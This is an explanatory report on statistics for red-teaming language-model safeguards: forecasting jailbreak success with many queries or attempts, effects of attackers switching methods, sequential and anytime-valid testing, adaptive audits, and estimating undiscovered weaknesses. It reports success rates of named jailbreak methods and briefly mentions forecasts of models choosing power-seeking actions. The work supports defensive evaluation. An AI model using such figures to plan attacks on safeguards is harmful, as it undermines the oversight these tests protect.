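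In an invented example, the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10^−4 and the one-in-1,000 query has 10^−3, so the exponent shrinks in size by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the straight-line trend holds, it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, to 2.25 at 10,000 queries and about 1.7 at 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore 10^−1.7, or about one success in 50 tries, compared with one in 1,000 for the worst query in the test.

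Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They generated 100,000 queries for each and measured how likely four models, all now old, were to give a particular harmful answer. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest likelihood that any query among 10,000 to 90,000 would produce. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

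The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the others must typically have missed by a factor of several thousand. Many of the probabilities were so small that even a large relative error made little practical difference, and the average absolute error was under two percentage points. Still, a developer who relies on one such forecast can't tell whether it is among the bad ones.

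The forecasts did better in a smaller and more realistic trial. The researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When no test query worked more than half the time but some query in the larger set did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. It therefore missed a quarter of the cases a developer would most want to know about. The trial also tested forecasts only for sets of no more than 10,000 queries.

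Looking only at the worst query can also understate the danger. Jones and colleagues found that a set of queries can be likely to produce at least one harmful answer even when no single query works often, because many small chances add up. An attacker who needs only one harmful answer can therefore send many mediocre queries.

### Many attempts at each request

Measuring ASR@N, the success rate with N attempts at each request, takes a lot of compute when N is large. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a method, SABER, for predicting it from a small number of attempts in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*.

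Some requests are more likely to succeed on each attempt than others. The easy ones tend to succeed early, which leaves mostly hard ones, so the share that has failed on all N attempts shrinks more slowly than it would if every request had the same chance of success. In that case, the share would shrink exponentially and soon be close to zero. Feng and colleagues describe the variation in success chances with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The smaller α is, the more requests have a success chance close to zero.

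A request whose chance of success is θ on each attempt survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests that survive. For large N, the result is close to a power law:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α)

Here C is a constant that depends on α and β. Each tenfold increase in attempts divides the surviving share by 10^α, which is 2.5 when α is 0.4 and 1.26 when α is 0.1. The earlier forecast from a uniform prior uses the same average, with α equal to 1 and β equal to n + 1, but its Beta distribution described uncertainty about a single rate rather than, as here, real differences between requests.

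To use SABER, a tester makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The most accurate version in most tests then starts from the measured ASR@n, so that C drops out:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose ASR@100 is 20%. To predict ASR@10,000, multiply the surviving 80% by (1/100)^α. With α at 0.4, about 13% of requests survive and ASR@10,000 is about 87%. With α at 0.1, half survive and it is about 50%. Two models with the same result after 100 attempts can thus be very different targets for a patient attacker. To get answers to 90% of the requests, the attacker would need about 18,000 attempts at each in the first case and about 107 billion in the second. (Feng and colleagues describe the effect of α the other way round in one passage, but their formulas agree with these figures.)

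SABER was tested on 159 harmful requests, using three attack methods, two target models and two automated judges. Each of the 12 combinations was run 10,000 times on every request to establish the true curve, and SABER then predicted ASR@1000 from only 100 attempts per request. Its predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A naive method that uses each request's observed success rate directly was off by 12.04 points, mainly because it treats a request that failed 100 times as impossible. SABER's largest error was about six points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. Its predictions were more often too low than too high, which is the more dangerous error because it understates the risk.

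The evidence stops at 1,000 attempts, so the 10,000-attempt figures above extrapolate to ten times the tested range. In the paper's own statistical test, the Beta distribution fitted only 9 of the 12 combinations. It also implies that every request will eventually succeed. If a filter blocks some requests every time, the curve levels off below 100%, and Feng and colleagues provide a version of the formula for that case. But after 100 failures, a tester can't tell whether a request never works or works once in 10,000 tries, so it is hard to estimate in advance where the curve will level off.

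SABER is also least useful for the best-protected models. If every attempt at every request fails, α can't be estimated from the counts, and the most likely fit predicts that no attack will ever succeed. A tester with no successes has to go back to the rule of three or measure elicitation probabilities.

### When the attacker changes method

All of these forecasts assume that future attempts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. This is most plausible for ordinary use. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose actions such as seeking power when companies set it up for different jobs, and their average error was about five percentage points. Unlike attackers, the companies in that scenario are not trying to cause the failure, so they have no reason to depart from what the developer tested.

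Feng and colleagues' own results show how much changing the method can matter. The table gives their figures for a single target, GPT-4.1-mini, with a single judge. The single-attempt rates come from the fitted distributions.

| Attack method | α | ASR@1 | ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 0.16 | 27% | 75.2% |
| Text augmentation | 0.37 | 15% | 92.6% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 0.99 | 20% | 99.97% |

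ADV-LLM looks the most dangerous after one attempt but is the least dangerous after 1,000. A tester who used only ADV-LLM would have predicted an ASR@1000 of about 74%, almost exactly right for that method, but an attacker who switched to Jailbreak-R1 would have got answers to practically every request. If the power law held that far, ADV-LLM would need around 10^21 attempts at each request to do as well. No realistic number of extra attempts can match a switch to a better method, so a forecast that varies only the number of attempts can leave out most of the danger.

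Even occasional use of a new method can push the success rate above the bound given by the rule of three. Suppose 3,000 failures give a bound of 0.1%, but 1% of later attempts use a new method that works 20% of the time. The overall success rate is now at least 0.2%, twice the bound, and 1,000 attempts have about an 86% chance of at least one success. Testers could not have predicted this from the original 3,000 failures, or from another 30,000 of the same kind.

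Once attackers adapt, the upper limits therefore no longer hold: the 3/n bound, the Bayesian forecast and any claim that the worst query or ASR@N will stay below its predicted value. The lower limits still hold as long as the system has not changed, because an attacker who knows a better method can still use the old ones. If SABER correctly predicts that a known method will reach 87% after 10,000 attempts, an attacker who knows that method and can make that many attempts can do at least as well. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993, as did Butler and Finelli, that testing can't establish extreme reliability even when conditions stay the same. That result still holds too, and an opponent who changes the conditions makes reliability harder to establish.

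Testers can account for some adaptation by counting each whole campaign, rather than each prompt, as one trial, as in the earlier example of 60 testers with 40 hours each. Adjusting an attack in response to earlier replies then happens within a trial and no longer breaks the assumptions. But a bound of 0.1% would take 3,000 such campaigns, or 120,000 hours of skilled work, and it would still not cover attackers with methods or AI tools the testers lacked.

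The other option is to keep measuring after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in real traffic and updating the forecast as queries arrive. If queries scored well above the fitted line, the developer would learn that the old forecast no longer applies, possibly before anyone gets a harmful answer. This works only while attackers practise on the developer's own service, because someone who has downloaded a model can make any number of attempts without the developer seeing them.

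## Can testers watch the results and stop when they choose?

The rule of three works only if testers fix the number of attempts in advance. Most red-teamers instead look at results as they arrive, drop attacks that aren't working, and stop when the money runs out or the results look good. Statisticians have methods that allow all of this, but it is hard to say exactly what such a search has tested.

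### Why peeking misleads

Suppose a developer will approve a filter if testers can show that a particular attack gets past it less than 10% of the time, but the true rate is exactly 10%. Testers usually calculate a p-value, which here is the chance of seeing results at least as good as the actual ones if the true rate were 10%. By convention, they conclude that the rate is below 10% when the p-value is 5% or less. If they make 29 attempts and all fail, the p-value is 4.7%. If they always stop at 29 attempts, the developer will therefore wrongly approve the filter 4.7% of the time.

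Now suppose the team sees a success in the first 29 attempts and carries on. The p-value will still be below 5% if there is at most one success in 46 attempts, two in 61 or three in 76. A team that checked at only one of these four points would wrongly approve the filter less than 5% of the time, but a team that checks at all four and stops at the first good result does so 10.3% of the time. Statisticians call this error a false alarm, although here it gives false reassurance.

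The chance of a false alarm grows with each look at the results. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) explains that it typically rises to 100% if testers can go on for as long as they like. Statisticians have known about this since at least the 1940s, and one of them named it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". The practice remains common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

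Readers usually can't tell from the published numbers whether a team peeked, because 46 attempts with one success look the same whether or not the team had planned to stop at 29. A ban on peeking would therefore be hard to enforce. Ramdas and Wang argue for methods that stay valid when people peek.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known sequential method, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s for quality control in manufacturing. It compares two hypotheses. After each observation, the tester updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the data so far under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. The test ends when the ratio crosses an upper or lower boundary. With boundaries of 20 and 0.05, the chance of wrongly choosing either hypothesis is at most 5%.

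Suppose a developer would accept an attack success rate of 0.1% but not 1%, and wants to know which rate it has. Testers can track the ratio of the probability of their results under the lower rate to the probability under the higher one. The ratio starts at 1. Each failed attempt multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, which divides it by ten. If every attempt fails, the ratio reaches 20 after 332 attempts. It takes about 255 further failures to offset one success.

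| Successes so far | Failures needed to stop in favour of 0.1% | Stop in favour of 1% if failures so far are at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 332 | – |
| 1 | 586 | – |
| 2 | 840 | 177 |
| 3 | 1,095 | 432 |

A test with a fixed number of attempts and the same two error limits would need 628 attempts. If the true rate is 0.1%, the sequential test has a 72% chance of ending after 332. Ramdas and Wang report a similar saving for a test of whether a coin lands heads 50% or 60% of the time. The best fixed test takes 280 flips, while Wald's sequential test takes about 138 on average if the coin is fair and 139 if it lands heads 60% of the time. In their simulations, Wald's test took an average of 76 flips when the coin landed heads 65% of the time, but 235 when the rate was 55%, between the two hypotheses.

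After 332 failures, the rate could still be as high as about 0.9% by the rule of three, so the developer should not conclude that it is 0.1%. The test only compares 0.1% with 1%. An attack that succeeds 0.3% of the time, three times the acceptable rate, would pass more than half the time. Wald's test also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is rarely true when a red-teamer learns from each reply.

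### Evidence as winnings from a fair bet

A more recent approach avoids assuming a constant success rate by treating a test as a series of bets. A gambler who doubts that an attack succeeds at least 1% of the time starts with $1. Before each attempt, the gambler stakes all the money on a bet whose average payout is no more than the stake if the attack does succeed that often. If the gambler still becomes rich, the attack probably succeeds less than 1% of the time.

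Wald's ratio already describes such a bet. A failure multiplies the gambler's money by 0.999/0.99 and a success multiplies it by 0.1. If successes happen exactly 1% of the time, the average multiplier is

0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.999 + 0.001 = 1

The bet is therefore fair when the success rate is 1%. If the rate is 2%, the gambler loses about 0.9% of the stake on average each time. Even if the chance of success changes between attempts in response to anything that has happened so far, no bet favours the gambler as long as that chance never falls below 1%.

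The gambler's running total is an e-process. An e-process is a measure of evidence that is never negative and, if the hypothesis under test is true, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the tester stops. The tester can use everything seen so far to decide when to stop, without having planned a rule.

This protection comes from Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that an e-process ever reaches a given level. Suppose the gambler plans to leave at $20. Because the bets are fair at best, the gambler's average final wealth can't exceed the original $1. If the gambler reached $20 more than one time in 20, those wins alone would push the average above $1. The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 5%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives the inequality similarly and confirms that it holds however often the tester looks and however long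 the test runs. Testers can stop because the release date has arrived, or extend a test because the results are promising, without raising the error rate.

Testers who stop when they choose may need surprisingly few extra attempts. If the gambler bet everything on there being no successes, they would reach $20 after 299 failures, the same number a fixed test needs to rule out a success rate of 1%. But a single success would leave them with nothing. In Wald's version, the gambler needs 33 more failures because they keep some money back in case there is a success.

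Other methods that permit peeking require far more attempts. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, with a stated chance that all of them contain the true value. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends confidence sequences for testers who want to stop as soon as an estimate is accurate enough, since an ordinary confidence interval may fail if they use the data to decide when to stop. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for a confidence sequence and a rule to stop when the whole interval lies on one side of the tolerated rate. At 95% confidence, 3,000 failures and no successes give an upper limit of 3.2% under this formula, compared with 0.1% under the rule of three. Reaching 0.1% with the formula would take about 3.4 million failures. The formula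 is valid, but it doesn't account for how little rates close to zero vary from sample to sample. A developer testing for rare harms should therefore check how tight a method's limits are as well as whether it allows peeking.

An e-process also has a weakness when testers choose their own attacks. Someone could send the same hopeless prompt 332 times, watch it fail every time and reach a ratio of 20. That result would correctly count against the hypothesis that every attempt had at least a 1% chance of success, but the developer would have learned almost nothing about the safeguard.

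### What can an adaptive search test?

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) proposes two hypotheses to test, one about the model and one about the auditor, when the auditor chooses each case after seeing the last. This kind of audit can't estimate the model's average performance, because the auditor is deliberately looking for hard cases.

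Both depend on a definition of a failure mode. Take any group of inputs S that makes up at least a share ε of all inputs, and let V(S) be the model's average score on that group. The group is a failure mode if V(S) is below a chosen standard q. The hypotheses are then:

- **The model's null:** V(S) ≥ q for every group S with a share of at least ε. In other words, the model has no failure modes.
- **The auditor's null:** there is some attempt, no later than attempt m, from which every group the auditor chooses has V(S) < q. In other words, the auditor will find failure modes within a budget of m attempts and then keep choosing them.

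A null is a hypothesis that a test tries to reject. Rejecting the model's null means the model has a failure mode, while rejecting the auditor's null means the model has passed this auditor's test.

Each null has its own e-process, and the audit ends when either one reaches 20. To test the model's null, the auditor bets that the answers will be worse than q. For instance, if q is 85% and the auditor bets that 60% of answers will be right, each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's money by 2.67 and each right answer multiplies it by 0.71. Zhou and colleagues also built versions that adjust the size of the bet as results arrive, or split the initial stake among different starting times. Splitting the stake helps because an auditor usually needs some attempts to find the weak spot, and bets lost during those attempts then reduce only part of the money.

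The test of the auditor's null can't begin until attempt m, because before then an audit that is about to find a failure mode may look identical to one that isn't. Zhou and colleagues prove that before attempt m, no valid test can reject a false null at a higher rate than the maximum allowed for a true one. A larger m makes the audit stricter. They suggest choosing m according to the risk, or matching it to the number of cases a typical user would try. The second suggestion suits a product whose users might stumble on errors, but not one whose attackers are far more persistent than typical users.

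The two nulls can't both be true, since an auditor can't settle on failure modes that don't exist. The audit therefore needs no correction for running two tests, and the chance of a false alarm stays at 5%. However, both nulls are false when the model has a failure mode and the auditor isn't good enough to find it. The audit then correctly rejects the auditor's null and passes a flawed model.

Zhou and colleagues' main theorem gives a condition that rules this out. An auditor is "asymptotically consistent" if, whenever a failure mode exists, the auditor eventually chooses groups that fail. As m grows without limit, such an auditor's null is false exactly when the model's null is true, so passing the audit would mean that the model has no failure modes.

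### How the audits performed

The first experiment used GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions. Zhou and colleagues simulated whether a model answered each question correctly, so they knew where it was weak. They set the standard at 85%, m at 40, the smallest failure mode at 5% of inputs and the maximum at 250 observations. In the version with the largest flaw, the simulated model got 25% to 40% of chemistry questions right. In the version with the smallest flaw it got 60% to 77%, and in the version without flaws it got 92% to 96%. They ran each setting 100 times.

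The adaptive auditor was a group of small neural networks that predicted from a question's text whether the model would get it wrong, and retrained after every answer. It found the flaws much more often than auditors that fixed their sampling plan in advance, which frequently passed flawed models. An auditor that knew the weak spot from the start could prove it in as few as 15 to 25 observations. Every method usually passed a model with no flaws, but the adaptive auditors needed more observations because they were better at finding the hardest questions. The results were similar with m at 10 or 70.

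The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human experts had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories, and 11 categories fell below the 83% standard. The auditor started without accuracy figures for any category but learned to sample the worst ones most often (the correlation between accuracy and sampling frequency was −0.84).

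These experiments are good evidence that an adaptive audit can quickly find a sizeable weakness without raising false alarms. They are weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because the auditors were looking for ordinary mistakes on existing or generated questions, not trying to get past a safeguard. All the auditors were also automated, and Zhou and colleagues leave human testers, and teams of humans and AI, to future work.

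### Eventually finding every failure mode

Asymptotic consistency is easier to satisfy than it sounds. An auditor who keeps sampling at random and learns from the results can meet the condition, because every group above the minimum size will eventually turn up. But the guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. An audit with a budget of 40 may end long before then, and the auditor couldn't tell from the results.

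The minimum size, ε, matters even more. With ε at 5%, a random sample lands in a given failure mode about once every 20 attempts, so an auditor soon has failures to learn from. A hand-crafted jailbreak may make up only one input in a billion, so an auditor sampling at random would almost never see it. The jailbreak would also have almost no effect on the average score of any group that makes up 5% of inputs. A model could therefore satisfy the null hypothesis and still give dangerous help to everyone who knows the jailbreak.

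Testers could try to solve this by counting shares of attacks instead of shares of ordinary requests. For example, they might have an AI write attacks and define a failure mode as any family that makes up at least 5% of its output. Zhou and colleagues conclude that when an audit uses generated test cases, its results apply to the distribution of cases the generator produces. An audit that finds nothing may therefore miss failures that the generator rarely or never produces. An attack method that someone invents next year has a share of zero in this year's output, so it would fall below any threshold ε.

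Zhou and colleagues therefore warn against claiming that a model is robust in general when the auditor is weak. Their theorem reduces the problem of testing a model to that of judging an auditor. This helps because a developer can check an auditor on positive controls, but success on those controls shows only that the auditor can find weaknesses of the same kinds.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise

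The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a tool for a different purpose, which is to save computing time when testers measure how often a model succeeds. Many evaluations ask a model every question the same number of times, even after the result is clear. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) introduces the tool, a free program called optstop that ends this repetition early.

The program uses Bayesian statistics to calculate a credible interval, a range that contains the true success rate with a stated probability given the data and the prior. It does this for each question and for the evaluation as a whole, and it applies two stopping rules:

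- **Precision:** stop when the interval is narrow enough. By default, the 97% interval must be less than five percentage points wide.
- **Stabilisation:** stop when the interval has practically ceased to narrow, so that more data would add little.

Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, which combined three kinds of scoring with low, medium and high performance. The researchers ran all of the roughly 2,000 trials planned for each setting and noted where optstop would have stopped. It would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials, and 81% on average. Stopping early would have changed the scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points and never by more than 2.2.

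AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that stopping early is most dangerous when a model rarely succeeds, because one rare success "can be the whole point of the test". When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so in practice the interval must be less than one percentage point wide. None of the nine settings tested this feature, because the lowest success rate among them was about 5%.

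Pilditch tested the extra caution separately on simulated data in which 0.65% of trials succeeded. Without it, the program stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, the program continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. However, this test applied the extra caution to any estimate below 10%, while the default threshold is 1%. Because 2.7% is above the default threshold, it is unclear whether the default settings would have prevented the early stop.

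The program has other limits for anyone testing a strong safeguard. Its model of pass-or-fail results sets a minimum success rate of 0.25% for every question, so it can't support a claim that the overall rate is under 0.1%, however many attempts fail. Its intervals also lack the guarantee that an e-process provides. In simulations with moderate variation between questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Optstop also assumes that questions come in random order. Pilditch cautions that choosing them adaptively may make its stopping decisions invalid, so it doesn't suit most red teaming by skilled people.

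### A precise answer about one attack

Even a perfect version of optstop would measure only how often the tested attacks succeed now. A precise estimate of one jailbreak's success rate can't reveal a better jailbreak that nobody has tried, and an attacker needs only the best available method.

Pilditch found that estimates settle faster when a model's score is near the bottom or top of the scale than when it is in the middle. A precision rule would therefore tend to stop testing sooner for an attack that almost never works than for one that works half the time. The extra caution below 1% delays the stop, but only by collecting more results from the same weak attack.

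Testers can stop repeating an attack once they have a precise estimate of how often it succeeds, but that precision is not a good reason to stop looking for other attacks. Pilditch suggests using the saved computing where uncertainty and the stakes for safety are greatest, which for a safeguard would include new kinds of attack. If optstop cut a planned 2,000 trials to 400, the testers could use the other 1,600 on methods they had not yet tried.

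When a new searcher arrives, the statistical test has to start again. Suppose a team of contractors reaches a ratio of 20 against the hypothesis that each of their attacks has at least a 1% chance of success, and a more capable AI attacker then becomes available. The contractors' successes still count against the safeguard, but their failures don't carry over, because those bets were about the contractors' attacks. To make the same claim about the AI attacker, the developer would have to start with a new $1 and see at least another 332 failures under Wald's test. The 5% limit on error applied only to the contractors' search, whenever they chose to stop.

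## Can a falling rate of discovery show how many weaknesses remain?

Early in a red-teaming campaign, testers often find weaknesses, which the developer repairs as the search continues. New finds usually become rarer as the easy ones run out. Since the early 1970s, software engineers have tried to use that slowdown to estimate how many faults are left, and some also use it to choose the release date that costs least. They fit a curve, called a software reliability growth model, to the times at which testers found faults. Pai (2013), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models*, classes these models as "black box" because they use only the record of failures, not information about how the program is built. That makes them tempting to apply to AI models, whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

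### Two curves through the same finds

The Jelinski-Moranda model of 1972 is one of the oldest. It assumes that a program starts with N faults and that each has the same constant chance, φ, of causing a failure in any hour of testing. Engineers remove a fault as soon as it shows itself, and they never add a new one. After i repairs, testers therefore find the next fault at a rate of

φ × (N − i)

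Every repair lowers the rate by the same amount.

The Goel-Okumoto model keeps the constant φ and the perfect repairs but treats the number of finds as random. N becomes the number that testers would expect to find if they went on for ever. By time t they expect to have found

μ(t) = N × (1 − e^(−φt))

The curve of cumulative discoveries rises towards a ceiling of N, the estimated total number of weaknesses. The estimate of how many remain is N minus the number found so far. The Jelinski-Moranda model gives the same curve on average.

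Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, proposed a curve without a ceiling. In their model each find lowers the rate by the same percentage, so the rate never reaches zero. The expected number of finds is

μ(t) = a × ln(1 + bt)

where a and b are constants chosen to fit the data. This shape suits a program whose faults vary greatly in how easily they show themselves, since testers soon clear the obvious ones and then work through a long tail of rare ones.

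Suppose testers find 16 weaknesses in a safeguard in the first 100 hours and 8 more in the next 100, for a total of 24. Under the Goel-Okumoto model, finds keep halving every 100 hours, so the total approaches 32 and eight weaknesses remain. The Musa-Okumoto model also fits the totals at 100 and 200 hours exactly, with a at about 16.6 and b at about 0.016.

| Hours of testing | Goel-Okumoto: expected finds | Musa-Okumoto: expected finds |
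|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 16 |
| 200 | 24 | 24 |
| 300 | 28 | 29 |
| 500 | 31 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 47 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 85 |

At hour 300 the curves are little more than one find apart, and chance alone would typically move the count for those hundred hours by about two. Testers would need several hundred more hours of testing to learn which curve was right, but they need the curve to decide whether to keep testing at all. The choice of curve matters a great deal because, at hour 1,000, the next find is about 4,600 hours away under Goel-Okumoto but 64 hours away under Musa-Okumoto.

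Even if Goel-Okumoto is the right model, small changes in the timing of finds can change the ceiling a lot. If two of the first 16 finds had come just after hour 100 instead of just before it, the split would have been 14 and 10 and the ceiling 49. If four had, the split would have been 12 and 12, and the model would have given no ceiling.

More data help, but a curve's good fit to past discoveries doesn't guarantee that it will predict later ones. *Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) allows predictions from a fitted curve only if testing and use do not change radically. Huynh (2026), in *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, gives an example from an old IBM failure record. A curve fitted to 14 days of data steepened throughout those days, but when extended to day 21, it starts to level off at about day 14.6. The data showed no slowdown, so the predicted one came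 from the formula. Huynh also tried to infer from simulated records how many such bends the true curve had. For one group of 200 records, the procedure settled on a single answer in only 22 cases, and 11 of those answers were wrong.

### A bound that doesn't need a curve

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, avoided choosing a curve by asking how bad things could be on average. Take a fault that causes failures at a rate of λ per hour. The chance that it goes unnoticed for t hours is e^(−λt), so after that time it adds, on average,

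λ × e^(−λt)

to the program's failure rate. A fault with a high λ has almost certainly shown itself and gone. One with a very low λ is probably still there but rarely does anything. The worst case lies between them, at λ = 1/t, where the fault adds 1/(et), with e about 2.718. For N faults the expected failure rate is therefore at most

N/(et)

With 32 faults and 200 hours of testing, the bound is one failure every 17 hours. After 1,000 hours it is one every 85 hours, far more cautious than Goel-Okumoto's 4,600 hours, because the bound allows some faults to be much harder to find than others. The bound on the failure rate also falls slowly, halving only when the testing time doubles. In *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002), the same two researchers calculate that a program with a single fault could need up to 3.7 years of testing to have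 a 90% chance of running for one year without failure.

The bound depends on four conditions. Each fault's rate must stay constant, so inputs must keep coming from the same distribution. Repairing one fault must not affect the others, no two faults may cause the same failure, and engineers must notice and repair a fault the first time it causes a failure. If they typically need d failures to repair a fault correctly, the bound becomes Nd/(et). This correction matters for safeguards because a first repair may block only the reported prompt.

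The bound also applies to an average over many programs like this one. A fault with a rate of 4/t has about a 2% chance of surviving t hours. If it does, it alone causes failures at eleven times the rate the bound allows for one fault.

Above all, the calculation needs N, which the test doesn't supply. Engineers can estimate the number of faults in ordinary software before they test it, but it is hard to see where a comparable estimate for a language model would come from.

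### Estimates from repeat finds

Growth models assume that every weakness disappears once someone finds it. Other estimates are based on how often testers find the same weakness twice, so they work only if testers leave weaknesses open for a while.

A simple method is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Testers sort their successful attacks into kinds and count the kinds that have turned up exactly once. Dividing that count by the total number of successes estimates the chance that the next success will be of a new kind. If testers have made 200 successful attacks and eight were of a kind seen only once, the chance is about 4%. If 80 were, the chance would be about 40%, and the search would clearly be far from finished.

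The estimate makes no assumption about how many kinds exist or how common each one is, so its guarantee is weak. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error limit that holds whatever the true distribution. For 200 successes, the limit at 95% confidence is about 36 percentage points either way, so a tester can be 95% confident only that the chance of something new is below about 40%. The error is usually much smaller, but a tester can't tell from the data how much smaller.

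Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose the same fraction as a guide to releasing software. They show that it is too high on average, but in a single test it is often too low. When they simulated 25 reports of 20 equally common bugs, the estimate averaged 29.3%, compared with a 27.7% true chance of encountering an undiscovered bug. The estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of runs.

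For ordinary users, the probability of encountering a bug is a better measure than the number of bugs, because ten bugs behind an obscure menu affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. This reasoning doesn't apply to attackers, who look for obscure flaws on purpose.

The largest application to security testing is *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), which compares testing to a survey of species in a rain forest. An ecologist can roughly estimate how many species remain unseen from the number seen only once or twice. *STADS* applies this idea to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs and checks for crashes. Each route through the tested program counts as a species, including routes that end in a crash. The chance of finding a new crash therefore can't exceed the chance of finding any new route.

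In one run against an image-processing library, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs after 12 hours and found 4,944 routes, 447 of them only once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives a chance of about seven in a million that the next input would find a new route. After 24 hours, the chance was about eight in ten million. The fuzzer's display showed only the time since the last new route, which was 18 minutes at hour 12 and 31 seconds at hour 24. Anyone relying on it would have thought discovery was speeding up, although the chance of finding a new route with the next input had fallen about ninefold.

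Böhme also estimated the number of routes still missing with a formula from ecology called Chao1. If f₁ kinds have turned up once and f₂ twice, the number still unseen is about

f₁² / (2 × f₂)

At hour 12, with 447 routes seen once and 70 seen twice, the Chao1 estimate was about 1,430 missing routes. At hour 24, with 95 and 42, it was 107. By the end of a week the fuzzer had found about 450 more routes than at hour 12, and about 300 more than at hour 24. The one-day estimate suggested that the search was 98% complete, but it was too low by a factor of almost three. This is less surprising because statisticians regard Chao1 as a lower bound, as *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) notes.

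Forecasts of how much of the library's code the fuzzer would reach were mostly accurate to within one percentage point. The largest error came early in the run. After ten minutes, the fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the code and was forecast to reach 71.7% by minute 15, but it reached 83.3% because it had made a breakthrough and built on the inputs that worked. Human red-teamers also build on what works, so their discoveries may come in similar jumps.

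### Overlap between two teams

Two teams that search separately can estimate the total from their overlap, a method known as capture-recapture because ecologists use it to count animals that they mark, release and catch again. If one team finds n₁ weaknesses, the other n₂, and m of them are the same, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses and a second team finds 15, ten of which the first team also found. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses, so its 15 are presumably about half of all the weaknesses, which makes the total about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain.

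Software engineers have used the method since Eick and others applied it to design reviews. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), that work covered 13 review sessions in which nobody knew the true number of defects, so it could not show whether the estimates were right.

The calculation assumes that one team is no more likely to find a weakness if the other team has found it. This assumption will usually fail in red-teaming, because some jailbreaks are easier than others for everyone to find. Suppose a safeguard has 100 weaknesses. Each team has an 80% chance of finding each of the 20 easy ones and a 5% chance of finding each of the 80 hard ones. On average, each team finds 20 weaknesses, including 13 that both teams find. The formula gives a total of about 31. The teams have found 27 between them, so they would conclude that about four remain,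 when the true number is 73.

Choosing teams with different backgrounds reduces this error but can cause the opposite one. If one team knows only biology and the other only hacking, they will find few of the same weaknesses even when each has found nearly everything in its own field, so the estimate will be too high.

Both teams also have to attack the same system. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version for software in which one team finds flaws and leaves them unrepaired to see whether another team finds them too. It cautions that the result may be of little use if developers change the code quickly. The paper also mentions planting flaws. If testers find 15 of 20 planted weaknesses, they have presumably found about three-quarters of the real ones. This works only if the planted weaknesses are as hard to find as the real ones, and nobody knows how hard the undiscovered ones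 are to find.

### What counts as one jailbreak?

All of these methods involve counting weaknesses, but it isn't obvious what to count as a single weakness. A fault in ordinary software is usually a piece of code that an engineer can point to and correct, whereas a jailbreak has no such location, and slightly different text may also work.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used a public set of 1,212 prompts that combine 91 attack templates with 300 harmful requests. If every prompt worked, a tester could report 1,212 weaknesses, 91, 300, or just one, which is that the model doesn't recognise disguised harmful requests. The results suggest that counting templates loses information, because success depended on the particular pairing of template and request, even after allowing for how strong each template was and how readily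 models refused each request.

The choice can change the estimate completely, even with the same data and formula. If the 200 successful attacks are sorted by template, eight are of a kind seen only once, so the estimated chance of finding a new kind is 4%. If they are sorted by exact wording, all 200 may be unique, which would make the estimate 100%. If they are sorted into five broad types of harm, each seen dozens of times, the estimate is zero.

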